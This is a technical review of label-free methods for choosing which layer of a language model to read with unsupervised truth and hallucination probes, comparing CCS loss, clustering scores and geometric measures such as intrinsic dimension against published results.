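For instance, replacing $(0.9, 0.2)$ with $(0.1, 0.8)$ leaves the symmetric loss at 0.02. The same replacement lowers the original loss of Burns and colleagues from 0.05 to 0.02, so the theorem needs the corrected version.

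Farquhar and colleagues point out that both theorems prove only that such probes exist as functions. A linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. This matters for choosing a layer because what a linear probe can express differs between layers. If truth were the only property that a linear probe could read from held-out pairs, a low loss on those pairs would be good evidence that the probe had found it. A low loss on the training pairs alone isn't good evidence when the hidden state is wide, because the probe can then fit nearly any labelling of them.

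The danger is that a distractor becomes easy to read at some layer and lowers the loss there. Suppose that a feature of strength $m$ places the two members of a pair at $m$ and $-m$, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. For a probe with large weights that reads this feature, the symmetric loss is the chance that both members land on the same side, $2\Phi(m)[1-\Phi(m)]$. Here are two layers with invented strengths:

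| Layer | Truth | Distractor | Loss if the probe reads truth | Loss if it reads the distractor | Accuracy of the lower-loss probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 98% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 50% |

Truth is equally strong at both layers, but the loss is lowest at layer 20, where CCS would find the distractor. Choosing the layer with the lowest loss therefore gives a selection gap of 48 points. Unlimited data would not fix this, and more restarts would make it worse, because they increase the chance that at least one run at layer 20 finds the distractor.

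The model's own answer is a plausible distractor of this kind, because it is a yes-or-no property of each question and should be easy to read from layers near the output. On misleading prompts, the loss could therefore be lowest at the layers a researcher should avoid. The UnifiedQA result is evidence against this, but it comes from only one model.

### Noise from random restarts

The minimum in the confidence loss means that CCS can settle on different solutions from different starting weights. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* measured how much this matters by training CCS with 30 random seeds on each dataset. These are five of the nine results, as mean accuracy and standard deviation in percent:

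| Dataset | Reading the answer token | Reading the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| imdb | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| ent_bank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| snli | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| rte | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

On the cities data, one run per layer would be enough. On ent_bank with the full stop, two runs at the same layer would typically differ more than many pairs of layers do. If two layers had the same average and a standard deviation of 16 points each, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of about 23 points.

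The paper's eigenvalues suggest that CCS was unreliable on some datasets because their contrast pairs failed to isolate a single feature that differs between the two texts. CCS can then reach several directions, and the starting weights influence which one it reaches. The random-word experiment of Farquhar and colleagues may be another case, since its 50 CCS runs differed only in their starting weights.

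Keeping the lowest-loss run reduces the noise but can bias the choice toward layers whose losses vary more. With ten restarts, the lowest of ten normally distributed losses is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose that the losses at layer 12 average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and those at layer 18 average 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The lowest of ten will average about 0.085 at layer 12 and 0.058 at layer 18, so layer 18 will usually be chosen even though its typical loss is higher.

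Comparing layers by their lowest-loss run is acceptable if the best run at layer 18 really found a better solution. If its loss was low by chance on one set of held-out pairs, its advantage should mostly disappear on a second set. So it makes sense to choose each layer's run on one held-out set and compare the layers on another. Every layer also needs the same number of restarts, because more restarts tend to lower the minimum loss.

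To check whether the remaining differences between layers are real, a researcher can split the variance of the loss into two parts. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the variance between restarts within a layer and $\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the layers' true average losses. With $R$ restarts per layer, the share of the variance in the measured averages that reflects real differences is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/R}$$

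If the standard deviation is $\sigma_w = 0.04$ between restarts and $\sigma_b = 0.02$ between layers, differences between layers account for 20% of the variance in the measured layer averages with one restart per layer, 71% with ten and 88% with thirty. In practice, $\sigma_b^2$ can be estimated by subtracting $\sigma_w^2/R$ from the variance of the measured layer averages, where $R$ is the number of restarts per layer.

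The formula applies to averages, so the minimum needs a different check. For example, a researcher could train 50 probes at each layer, repeatedly draw ten per layer at random, and count how often the rule selects the same layer. Redrawing the held-out questions each time would also include the noise from the choice of questions. If the selected layer jumps from 9 to 25 between draws, the loss doesn't give a usable ranking. Even a stable choice may be a poor one, because a strong distractor could also produce it.

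### Does low loss go with high accuracy?

No published study appears to correlate the CCS loss with accuracy layer by layer. Burns and colleagues report accuracy across layers but not loss, and so does *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The existing evidence comes from comparing probes or objectives at fixed layers, and it suggests that loss and accuracy are fairly loosely related.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, replaced the CCS loss with their own Midpoint-Displacement loss. At one setting of its adjustable parameter, the probe's weights were very similar to those of CCS. At another, the probe had higher test accuracy than CCS.

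If CCS came close to minimizing its own loss, the more accurate probe must have had an equal or higher CCS loss on the training data. The difference may be large, because the outputs of these improved probes cluster around 0.5, as Farquhar and colleagues note. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.2 it would get by always outputting 0.4. So a probe can rank the two answers correctly and still have a high CCS loss, which is the measure the layer rule would use.

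The confidence term in the loss also contributes much more to accuracy than the consistency term. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* trained probes with each term alone on five datasets where CCS works well. The confidence term alone gave average accuracies of 81–100%, close to the 87–100% of full CCS, while the consistency term alone gave 60–70%. Restricting the weights to a fixed length and removing directions in which the training data don't vary did not make up for the missing confidence term, so that term does more than stop the probe from always answering 0.5.

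The paper's explanation is that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions of high variance. On film reviews, probes trained with this term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component. A very low consistency loss, by contrast, may mean only that the hidden states hardly vary along the probe's direction, so all the probabilities are near 0.5. Anyone who ranks layers by loss should therefore report the two terms separately.

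Roger also found that low loss doesn't identify a unique probe. He trained CCS repeatedly, each time forcing the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds when he trained on all datasets together, especially on UnifiedQA. This is mildly encouraging for choosing a layer, because many different low-loss directions can be accurate. But probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets, so a probe can have high accuracy at a layer without being trained to minimise the loss there.

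His experiments on GPT-J would be a good test of the layer rule. With ordinary prompts, CCS performed about equally well at the last layer and eight layers earlier. When he added a suffix such as "That's right!" after the answer, accuracy at the last layer sometimes dropped sharply, and the earlier layer did better. A supervised probe at the last layer was unaffected. If the held-out loss at the last layer rose along with the errors, the rule would have detected a real failure without labels. If the loss stayed low, CCS had probably found some other feature.

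A study of many layers would have to calculate the correlation between loss and accuracy separately for each model and dataset, because easy datasets probably have both lower losses and higher accuracies than hard ones.

### Choosing the most confident probe

The closest thing to a successful test of label-free selection uses confidence instead of the full loss. Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, trained small neural networks as probes on the final layer of several language models. Their probes force the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1, so there is no consistency loss left to compare. They train nine probes with the data in different orders and keep the one with the highest value of

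$$C = \sum_i \left|\,p(x_i^+) - 0.5\,\right|$$

On CUAD, a set of 38 tasks about clauses in legal contracts, they compared this with training a single probe. The average F1 scores were as follows:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident of nine probes | 93.4 | 80.1 |
| One probe | 93.1 | 70.4 |
| Most confident of nine, trained with the CCS loss | 92.1 | 69.6 |

Choosing by confidence made almost no difference on Mistral but added nearly 10 points on Llama. It also did better than a vote across the nine probes. These scores depend on labels to set each probe's sign, but not to choose between the probes. The last row shows that nine probes trained with the CCS loss did no better on Llama than a single probe trained with the new loss.

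Scoville and colleagues suggest that the candidates could also include probes with different prompts or other variations, and different layers would be easy to add. They didn't try this. All nine of their candidates read the same hidden states, so the distractors and their strengths were the same for every probe. Those strengths change across layers, so the most confident probe could come from the layer where a distractor is strongest, as in the example with layers 14 and 20.

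Overfitting is a problem here too. Unless they say otherwise, Scoville and colleagues train and evaluate on the same unlabelled examples. A neural network with two hidden layers can fit arbitrary labellings even more easily than a linear probe can, so its confidence on those examples may reveal little about the layer. Comparing layers by confidence would again require held-out pairs. Even then, confidence has a disadvantage compared with the CCS loss, because when the probabilities must add up to 1, the probe cannot call both answers true, an error that would have revealed a problem.

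## Does a clear split into two clusters mark a good layer?

If truth is salient at a layer, the contrast-pair differences should form two clusters, one for questions whose right answer is "Yes" and one for those whose right answer is "No". Burns and colleagues found that true and false examples often cluster this way. This suggests another way to choose a layer, which is to measure how cleanly the differences split at each layer and pick the one with the cleanest split.

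### Three measures that need no labels

All three measures start from one difference per question, $c_i = \tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$, which the researcher computes at each layer after subtracting the group means. These differences average to zero, so zero is the natural boundary between two clusters of equal size.

The simplest measure is the share of variance on the first principal component,

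$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the differences along the $j$-th component. To rank layers, run PCA on the differences at each one and choose the layer with the largest share.

This measure is closely related to the CCS loss. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of a pair's two normalised hidden states along some direction. Laurito and colleagues point out that, because both have mean zero,

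$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which makes a probe confident. The last term is large when the two texts lie on opposite sides of zero, which makes the probe consistent. A direction with high variance therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, so choosing a layer by variance will often lead to the same mistakes as choosing it by CCS loss.

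A large share of variance doesn't require two clusters, however. A single elongated cloud of points has one too. Burns and colleagues also note that variance isn't intrinsic to what a network does, because a direction can be stretched at one layer and shrunk again at the next without changing the output. They therefore propose a second method, bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction $\theta$ that minimises

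$$L(\theta) = \frac{\text{var}\{\theta^\top c_i \mid \theta^\top c_i < 0\} + \text{var}\{\theta^\top c_i \mid \theta^\top c_i \ge 0\}}{\text{var}\{\theta^\top c_i\}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the variances on the two sides of zero, and the denominator is the total variance. Two tight, distant clusters give a ratio near 0, and rescaling the direction doesn't change it. A single normal distribution centered at zero gives 0.73. If a feature puts half the questions at $m$ and half at $-m$, with noise of standard deviation 1, the ratio is 0.64 for $m = 1$, 0.37 for $m = 2$ and 0.20 for $m = 3$.

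To rank layers by this loss:

1. Start from a random direction of length 1 and take 20 gradient steps, rescaling the direction to length 1 after each.
2. Repeat from 20 random starts and keep the direction with the lowest loss.
3. Compute that direction's loss on held-out pairs.
4. Choose the layer where the held-out loss is lowest.

The first two steps use the settings of Burns and colleagues, who worked on one layer at a time. The held-out pairs are needed for the same reason as with CCS, which can fit almost any labelling of its training pairs when the hidden state is wide.

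As a probe, bimodal salience search averaged 70.2% accuracy and the PCA probe averaged 70.1%, but the differences were large on some models. Bimodal salience search scored 79.0% on T0, compared with 65.3% for PCA, and 83.4% on UnifiedQA with the misleading prefix, compared with 76.7% for PCA. On RoBERTa, PCA was about 2 points better.

The third measure is the silhouette score. At each layer, a clustering algorithm such as k-means splits the differences into two groups. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the points in the other group. Its silhouette is

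$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The layer's score is the average of $s$ over all points. It is close to 1 when the two groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when the distances between the groups are no larger than the distances within them. The rule is to pick the layer with the highest score.

### Separation scores that use true labels

Papers often report separation scores by layer, but most calculate them from known categories. *LASA* (2026) uses the silhouette formula above, with texts grouped by their known language or meaning. *CLUE* (2025) measures the distance between the average successful attempt at a problem and the average failed one. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) uses category separation to choose a layer. It sorts 512 sampled responses to each arithmetic puzzle by solution category, compares the separation of the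 categories at every layer of Qwen3-8B, and chooses layer 32.

The Fisher ratio, which divides the variance between classes by the variance within them, has the same limitation. Its formula resembles the reciprocal of the bimodality loss. Bimodal salience search defines its two groups by the sign of $\theta^\top c_i$, but the Fisher ratio needs someone to assign each question to a class.

With labels, a score for how well the two clusters separate can follow a probe's accuracy fairly closely. Aiersilan divided the distance between the average truthful and average hallucinated state by the spread within each class. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, this ratio rose through the early layers and levelled off at about the depth where probes did best, and he reports the same pattern for his other models and datasets. But calculating the ratio requires knowing the true classes, which have to be replaced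 by inferred groups when there are no labels.

### A clean split on the wrong feature

None of the label-free measures refers to truth, so a strong distractor will raise a layer's score just as truth would. The two-feature model makes it easy to see how much damage this can do. Suppose that truth has strength 1 and a distractor strength 3 at layer A, while truth has strength 2 and the distractor strength 1 at layer B:

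| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along truth | 2 | 5 |
| Variance along the distractor | 10 | 2 |
| Share of variance on the first component | 83% | 71% |
| Lowest bimodality loss | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Approximate silhouette | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy of the PCA probe | 50% | 98% |
| Supervised ceiling | 84% | 98% |

(The silhouettes are one minus the ratio of the average squared distances within and between groups, which is easier to calculate by hand than the exact score.)

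Layer A scores better on all three measures, even though the PCA probe performs at chance there. The selection gap is 48 points. More data wouldn't help, because these are the values for an unlimited number of pairs.

No refinement of the measures can fix this, because any score calculated only from the shape of the cloud of differences would stay the same if the two features swapped strengths. If layer A had truth at strength 3 and the distractor at strength 1, the cloud would have the same shape and every score in the table would be unchanged, but the PCA probe would be 99.9% accurate instead of 50%.

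The criterion can still work if the distractor stays at roughly the same strength while truth grows. In the earlier four-layer example, the distractor had strength 1.5 throughout:

| Strength of truth | PCA probe | Bimodality loss | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.51 | 62% |
| 1.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 52% |
| 1.6 | 95% | 0.48 | 52% |
| 2.0 | 98% | 0.37 | 61% |

The bimodality loss correctly selects the last layer. The share of variance narrowly selects the first, because truth is so weak there that the distractor accounts for most of the remaining variance. Adding one coordinate of pure noise reverses this ranking, with shares of 52% for the first layer and 54% for the last. In a real hidden state, the ranking would depend on how much unrelated variance each layer contains.

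The loss also barely changes when accuracy jumps. Between the second and third layers, the PCA probe's accuracy rises by 45 points while the loss falls by only 0.03. The loss depends on whichever feature is stronger, and at the crossing point the two features are about equally strong. So researchers can't expect a plot of loss against depth to drop sharply where truth becomes the stronger feature.

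Bimodality has one advantage over variance near that point. When truth and the distractor are equally strong, PCA can return a mixture of the two. At strength 1.5, the bimodality loss is 0.51 for either feature alone but 0.68 for an equal mixture, because the mixture places half the questions in a clump around zero. Bimodal salience search should therefore find one feature or the other, though it may find the wrong one.

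### Readable truth without visible clusters

The opposite mistake is to reject a layer because it shows no clusters. Wang and colleagues calculated silhouettes with the true classes, correct and hallucinated, at the layers they had selected in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They did this twice, once for the last token the model generated and once for the last token of its first sentence. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, repeating or contradicting itself, and this made the final token a noisy place to look. Here are the silhouettes beside the AUROC of their supervised probe, a small neural network:

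| Dataset | Silhouette, last token | AUROC | Silhouette, first sentence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | -0.0007 | 0.67 | 0.0324 | 0.86 |
| SQuAD | 0.0006 | 0.64 | 0.0973 | 0.89 |
| HotpotQA | -0.0001 | 0.78 | -0.0011 | 0.83 |
| TriviaQA | 0.0059 | 0.75 | 0.1006 | 0.88 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.0118 | 0.79 | 0.2605 | 0.92 |

On HotpotQA, the silhouette at the last token is almost zero, yet the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.78 on more than 7,000 test questions. Moving the probe to the first sentence raises the AUROC to 0.83 but makes the silhouette slightly worse. The silhouette would be even less useful without labels, because a clustering algorithm would have to find the two classes before scoring them.

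The number of dimensions explains most of this. Suppose that truth puts the two classes at $m$ and $-m$ along one coordinate, and that all $D$ coordinates have independent noise of standard deviation 1. The average squared distance is $2D$ between two points of the same class and $2D + 4m^2$ between points of different classes. When $D$ is large, the silhouette is therefore about

$$s \approx 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2D}{2D + 4m^2}} \approx \frac{m^2}{D}$$

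The silhouette counts all coordinates equally, so noisy coordinates can bring it close to zero even when a linear probe could separate the classes using just one coordinate. An AUROC of 0.78 corresponds to $m = 0.55$, and with 100 noisy coordinates the silhouette would then be about 0.003. Even at $m = 2$, where a linear probe is 98% accurate, 1,000 noisy coordinates would reduce the silhouette to 0.004.

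The table does give clustering some support. At the end of the first sentence, datasets with higher silhouettes mostly have higher AUROCs too. But this compares only five datasets, each at a single layer, and the scores use true labels. Wang and colleagues also used the hidden states of individual answers. Contrast-pair differences should contain less unrelated variation, so their silhouettes may well be higher.

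Calculating the silhouette on only the first few principal components removes most of the noise, but it helps only if truth is among those components. Otherwise, the researcher has discarded truth and is measuring how cleanly the remaining distractors separate.

### Does removing known distractors help?

If the researcher could remove the distractor completely in the two-layer example, layer B would score better on both measures. The first component's share would be 67% at layer A and 83% at layer B, and the bimodality losses would be 0.64 and 0.37.

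Distractors don't have to be removed completely. Both measures switch to layer B once the distractor at layer A falls below strength 2, the strength of truth at layer B. In general, for the bimodality loss to pick the layer where truth is strongest, no distractor at any layer in the sweep can be stronger than truth is there. If even one layer keeps a stronger distractor, that layer would rank above the best layer for truth.

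Laurito and colleagues' cluster normalisation can meet this condition when the distractor is simple. When random words were added to film reviews, the first principal component of the differences separated the reviews by which of two words had been added. After cluster normalisation, it separated positive reviews from negative ones. A separation score calculated on the normalised differences would at least have measured sentiment.

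On prompts that state Alice's opinion, however, cluster normalisation barely improved the PCA probe, which stayed well below the supervised ceiling. Because the first component remained about as poor a guide to truth, its share of variance probably wouldn't have become a better way to rank layers.

The clustering runs separately at each layer, which makes layers harder to compare. It might isolate the distractor at layer 12 but miss it at layer 20, where the pair averages form less distinct groups. Layer 20 could then look better only because it still contains the distractor. The method also divides by the standard deviation within each cluster, which changes the shape of the distribution that the separation measures are meant to describe.

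The data used to rank the layers would also be normalised differently from the data the probe will read. Laurito and colleagues apply cluster normalisation only in training and use ordinary normalisation on the test set, because new data may not fall into the same clusters. A clean split in the normalised training data therefore doesn't guarantee a clean split at test time. They probed most models at 75% of their depth rather than choosing a layer by separation, after preliminary experiments in which probes were more accurate at depths between 50% and 90%.

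A known distractor allows an easier check. If the prompts contain Alice's opinion, the researcher knows what she said about each review without knowing which reviews are positive. The researcher can then compare the two clusters at each layer with her opinions and discard any layer where they largely match. In the two-layer example, the clusters at layer A would match the distractor on 99.9% of questions, and those at layer B on 50%. This wouldn't work if Alice were usually right, since clusters based on truth would match her opinions too. For the same reason, the check doesn't work when the distractor is the model's own answer to ordinary questions, which is usually right.

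### Tests of clustering scores as layer selectors

No one appears to have published a test of any of these three measures, applied to contrast-pair differences, as a way to choose a layer for a truth probe. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares label-free rules for choosing a layer on general language tasks, such as classifying news articles and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its main results cover 383 combinations of encoder model, dataset and set-up.

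One of their rules uses the first component's share of variance, but picks the layer where that share is lowest. The reasoning is that a useful layer should spread its information over many directions instead of concentrating it in a few. On average, this rule did 0.73 percentage points worse than always using the last layer, while the oracle layer did 3.00 points better. The rule picked one of the three best layers 40.2% of the time, and the last layer was among the best three 38.9% of the time.

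A low share is a poor guide, but a high share may be one too, since both rules could do worse than using the last layer. Batra and colleagues measured whole hidden states, where a dominant component may have nothing to do with the task. In contrast-pair differences, a dominant component at least distinguishes the two answers. There are plausible arguments for preferring either a low or a high share, so a researcher would need evidence from truth probes before trusting either rule.

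The most encouraging result comes from images. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) clustered images using the outputs of various networks and found that the silhouette score, which needs no labels, correlated strongly with how well the clusters matched the true classes. The correlation was strongest after reducing the number of dimensions, as the formula $m^2/D$ would suggest, but it did not hold for networks with random weights. The paper cautions that nobody has validated the silhouette as a substitute for labels and recommends checking it against a small labelled sample.

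That study compared clusterings of images, and an image's class is usually the most prominent thing about it. A text's truth is often much less prominent than its topic, its wording or an opinion someone states in it. Even for images, a good clustering score isn't the same as a good probe. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compared linear probes with unsupervised clusters across the layers of an image classifier and concluded that the two assess a layer's information in different ways.

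## Can the geometry of the activations mark a good layer?

Separation scores measure how clearly the hidden states split into groups. Other label-free measures describe a layer's overall geometry, such as how many directions its hidden states occupy, rather than any particular feature. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether such measures can be used to choose a layer. At every layer of a language model, they used labels to train a small neural network to recognise hallucinated answers. They then checked how well this probe did at the layer each criterion selected.

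They compared seven criteria. Three require labels: the validation loss, the relative gradient norm and the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients. The other four need only the hidden states: RankMe, curvature, the maximum intrinsic dimension, and a new rule called the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension.

### RankMe and curvature

Put the hidden states of $N$ texts at one layer into a matrix $Z$, with one row per text. The singular values $\sigma_k$ of $Z$ measure how far the rows extend along each of its main directions. RankMe converts them into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

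$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{RankMe}(Z) = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

RankMe gives an effective number of directions. It is 4 for four equal shares and 2.6 for shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Wang and colleagues choose the layer with the highest RankMe, reasoning that a linear boundary is more likely to separate two classes when the data occupy more directions.

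Curvature describes the path that the hidden states trace from token to token within a text. Let $h_t$ be the hidden state of token $t$ and $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ the step that leads to it. The curvature of a text with $T$ tokens is the average angle between successive steps:

$$\text{curvature} = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=3}^{T} \arccos\left(\frac{v_{t-1}^\top v_t}{\lVert v_{t-1}\rVert\,\lVert v_t\rVert}\right)$$

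A straight path has a curvature of 0 degrees. A path through unrelated random vectors in a high-dimensional space has a curvature of about 120 degrees, because each step partly reverses the one before. The criterion picks the layer with the lowest average curvature, on the hypothesis that a straighter path means the layer has compressed redundant information.

One limitation of curvature is that it depends mostly on the questions when contrast pairs have single-token answers. In a decoder-only model, the two texts in a pair have identical hidden states up to the answer, so they share every angle except the last.

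### Intrinsic dimension

Hidden states with 4,096 coordinates may vary in fewer than 4,096 independent ways. A rolled-up sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because two coordinates can identify any point on it. RankMe would count three directions because it doesn't account for curvature.

Wang and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, which uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. Let $r_{i,1}$ and $r_{i,2}$ be the distances from point $i$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let $\mu_i = r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$. Suppose that the points near $i$ are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface. The volume within distance $r$ is then proportional to $r^d$. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere closer than the second-nearest, so it lies within $r_{i,2}/m$ with probability $(1/m)^d$. Therefore

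$$P(\mu_i > m) = m^{-d}$$

In two dimensions, half of the points have a ratio above 1.41. In 20 dimensions, the corresponding figure is 1.035. TwoNN finds the value of $d$ that best fits the observed ratios. Wang and colleagues do this by linear regression, and a simple alternative is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \log \mu_i}$$

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of language model activations are usually far below the number of coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found that TwoNN estimates peaked at about 19–22 in each of six models, whose hidden states had between 768 and 2,048 coordinates.

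### The first effective peak

Wang and colleagues noticed that intrinsic dimension often peaks twice, first in the middle layers and then, often higher, near the output. They hypothesize that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, which is useful for detecting hallucinations. The second may reflect information about specific words, which returns as the model prepares to predict the next token. They therefore choose the layer at the first peak, even when the second is higher, after a check intended to exclude small early bumps.

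The rule goes through the peaks from shallow to deep, where a peak is any layer with a higher dimension than both of its neighbours. With a look-ahead of $w$ layers, it discards a peak at layer $\ell$ if both of these conditions hold:

- the dimension at layer $\ell + w$ is higher than at layer $\ell$;
- the dimension rises at every step from layer $\ell + 1$ to layer $\ell + w$.

It selects the first peak it doesn't discard, or the shallowest peak if it discards them all. Near the end of the network, the look-ahead stops at the last layer.

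Here is an invented 12-layer curve:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 16 |

The peaks are at layers 2, 6 and 11. With a look-ahead of 3, the rule compares layer 2, where the dimension is 8, with layers 3–5, where it rises from 7 to 9 to 12. The rule discards layer 2 because 12 is higher than 8. After layer 6 the dimension falls to 13, 12 and 11, so the rule selects layer 6. Choosing the maximum would have given layer 11.

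Look-aheads of 2 and 4 also give layer 6. But a look-ahead of 5 includes the drop from 15 to 13, which interrupts the rise after layer 2, so the rule selects layer 2. It's odd that a longer look-ahead can make the rule accept an early bump that a shorter one rejects.

Wang and colleagues used a look-ahead of 7 for most models and 3 for their smallest. They report that performance was stable over a wide range of values, except on one dataset in one setting. Real curves may therefore have few early bumps like the one at layer 2, but a researcher without labels couldn't check whether a given look-ahead had led to a good layer.

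### Results on question answering

The main experiment used five question-answering datasets and two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model answered the questions, and an answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the reference or if another language model judged it correct. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues used 9,000 labelled answers to train the probes, 1,000 for validation and 7,405 to 10,000 for testing. They calculated the geometric measures on the training and validation answers without using the labels.

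These are the average AUROCs at the layers that each criterion selected, with the probe reading the last token of the answer:

| Criterion | Labels needed to choose the layer? | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak | No | 0.7253 | 0.8531 |
| Lowest validation loss | Yes | 0.7250 | 0.8457 |
| Lowest curvature | No | 0.6970 | 0.8472 |
| Highest relative gradient norm | Yes | 0.6879 | 0.7713 |
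| Highest RankMe | No | 0.6860 | 0.7394 |
| Maximum intrinsic dimension | No | 0.6843 | 0.8071 |
| Highest signal-to-noise ratio | Yes | 0.6028 | 0.7436 |

The first effective peak has the highest average on both models, but it leads validation loss on Llama by only 0.0003. A single AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.005 with test sets of this size, so the two criteria are effectively tied there. That is still impressive, because the first effective peak uses no labels and validation loss used 1,000.

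The two criteria tie overall on Llama but differ more on some datasets. On TriviaQA, the first peak gave an AUROC of 0.7516, compared with 0.7861 for validation loss. That shortfall almost cancels the first-peak rule's gains on SQuAD, HotpotQA and PsiLoQA. On CoQA, the two criteria scored the same, probably because they chose the same layer.

The first peak has a clearer advantage over the maximum dimension. On HotpotQA with Mistral, the layer at the first peak scored 0.7982 and the layer at the maximum scored 0.6993. The maximum often fell in very late layers on HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA, as the two-peak hypothesis would predict.

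Wang and colleagues also tested three other Llama models, and repeated the experiment with the probe reading the end of the answer's first sentence:

| Model | First peak, last token | Validation loss, last token | First peak, first sentence | Validation loss, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.7253 | 0.7250 | 0.8752 | 0.8748 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.8531 | 0.8457 | 0.8687 | 0.8664 |
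| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7895 | 0.7853 | 0.8581 | 0.8523 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7542 | 0.7536 | 0.8339 | 0.8323 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.7061 | 0.7105 | 0.7860 | 0.7800 |

The first peak is ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, but by at most 0.008. It also beats curvature in all ten, by 0.004 to 0.034. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, moving the probe to the first sentence raised AUROC by 0.15. Changing the criterion would have raised it far less, unless the change replaced the worst criterion.

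### Summarisation and images

The rule also did well on two summarisation datasets, where the probe had to detect summaries that misrepresent a document. On Mistral, its average AUROC was 0.771, against 0.741 for curvature and 0.712 for validation loss. On Llama it was 0.608, slightly above the 0.600 for maximum dimension and the 0.591 for validation loss, but none of the criteria found a layer where the probe worked well. These datasets are useful evidence because the curves Wang and colleagues used to present the two-peak pattern came from the question-answering data.

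An experiment with an image-classification transformer suggests that the rule does more than pick a layer near the middle. Accuracy rose with depth up to the last layer, and the intrinsic dimension peaked at the second-to-last layer. The rule chose the second-to-last layer for look-aheads of 2 to 5. However, the experiment covered only one network and one dataset.

### Is the chosen layer special?

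To test whether the selected layer was better than its neighbours, Wang and colleagues trained logistic regression probes up to three layers on either side of it in Llama-3.1-8B. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Layer relative to the selected one | CoQA | SQuAD | TriviaQA | PsiLoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.751 | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.829 |
| −1 | 0.802 | 0.831 | 0.854 | 0.869 |
| 0 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.885 |
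| +1 | 0.813 | 0.831 | 0.856 | 0.792 |
| +3 | 0.783 | 0.857 | 0.847 | 0.873 |

The selected layer was the best of the seven, or within about 0.002 of the best, on all five question-answering datasets. However, some differences between layers look strange. On PsiLoQA, AUROC falls by 0.09 one layer after the selected one and has almost recovered two layers after that. The test set has more than 8,000 answers, so the drop is too large to be sampling error. It could be a training problem at that layer, since Aiersilan found that the performance of supervised probes varied smoothly with depth.

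Smooth curves would make it easier for any reasonable rule to look good. In Aiersilan's sweeps, even always picking one well-chosen layer per model would have seemed nearly optimal. Wang and colleagues compare criteria without including a supervised probe at a fixed middle layer, an important omission because a fixed middle layer is the obvious label-free alternative.

The best layer can also be very uncertain. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) estimated it for supervised deception probes in four models by repeatedly resampling the data. In a 34-layer model, the estimated best layer was 6, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 32. In a 62-layer model, it was 26, with an interval from 9 to 61. The distance between the layer a rule chooses and the oracle layer is therefore a poor measure of the rule's quality, and the selection gap is a better one.

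### Earlier links between geometry and performance

Wang and colleagues chose their geometric criteria partly because earlier work had linked such measures to performance. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the hidden states of every layer on 32 text tasks, such as classification and clustering, and found that intermediate layers often did better than the last one. In Pythia-410M, a small decoder-only model, a layer's average performance was strongly related to its curvature and several other measures.

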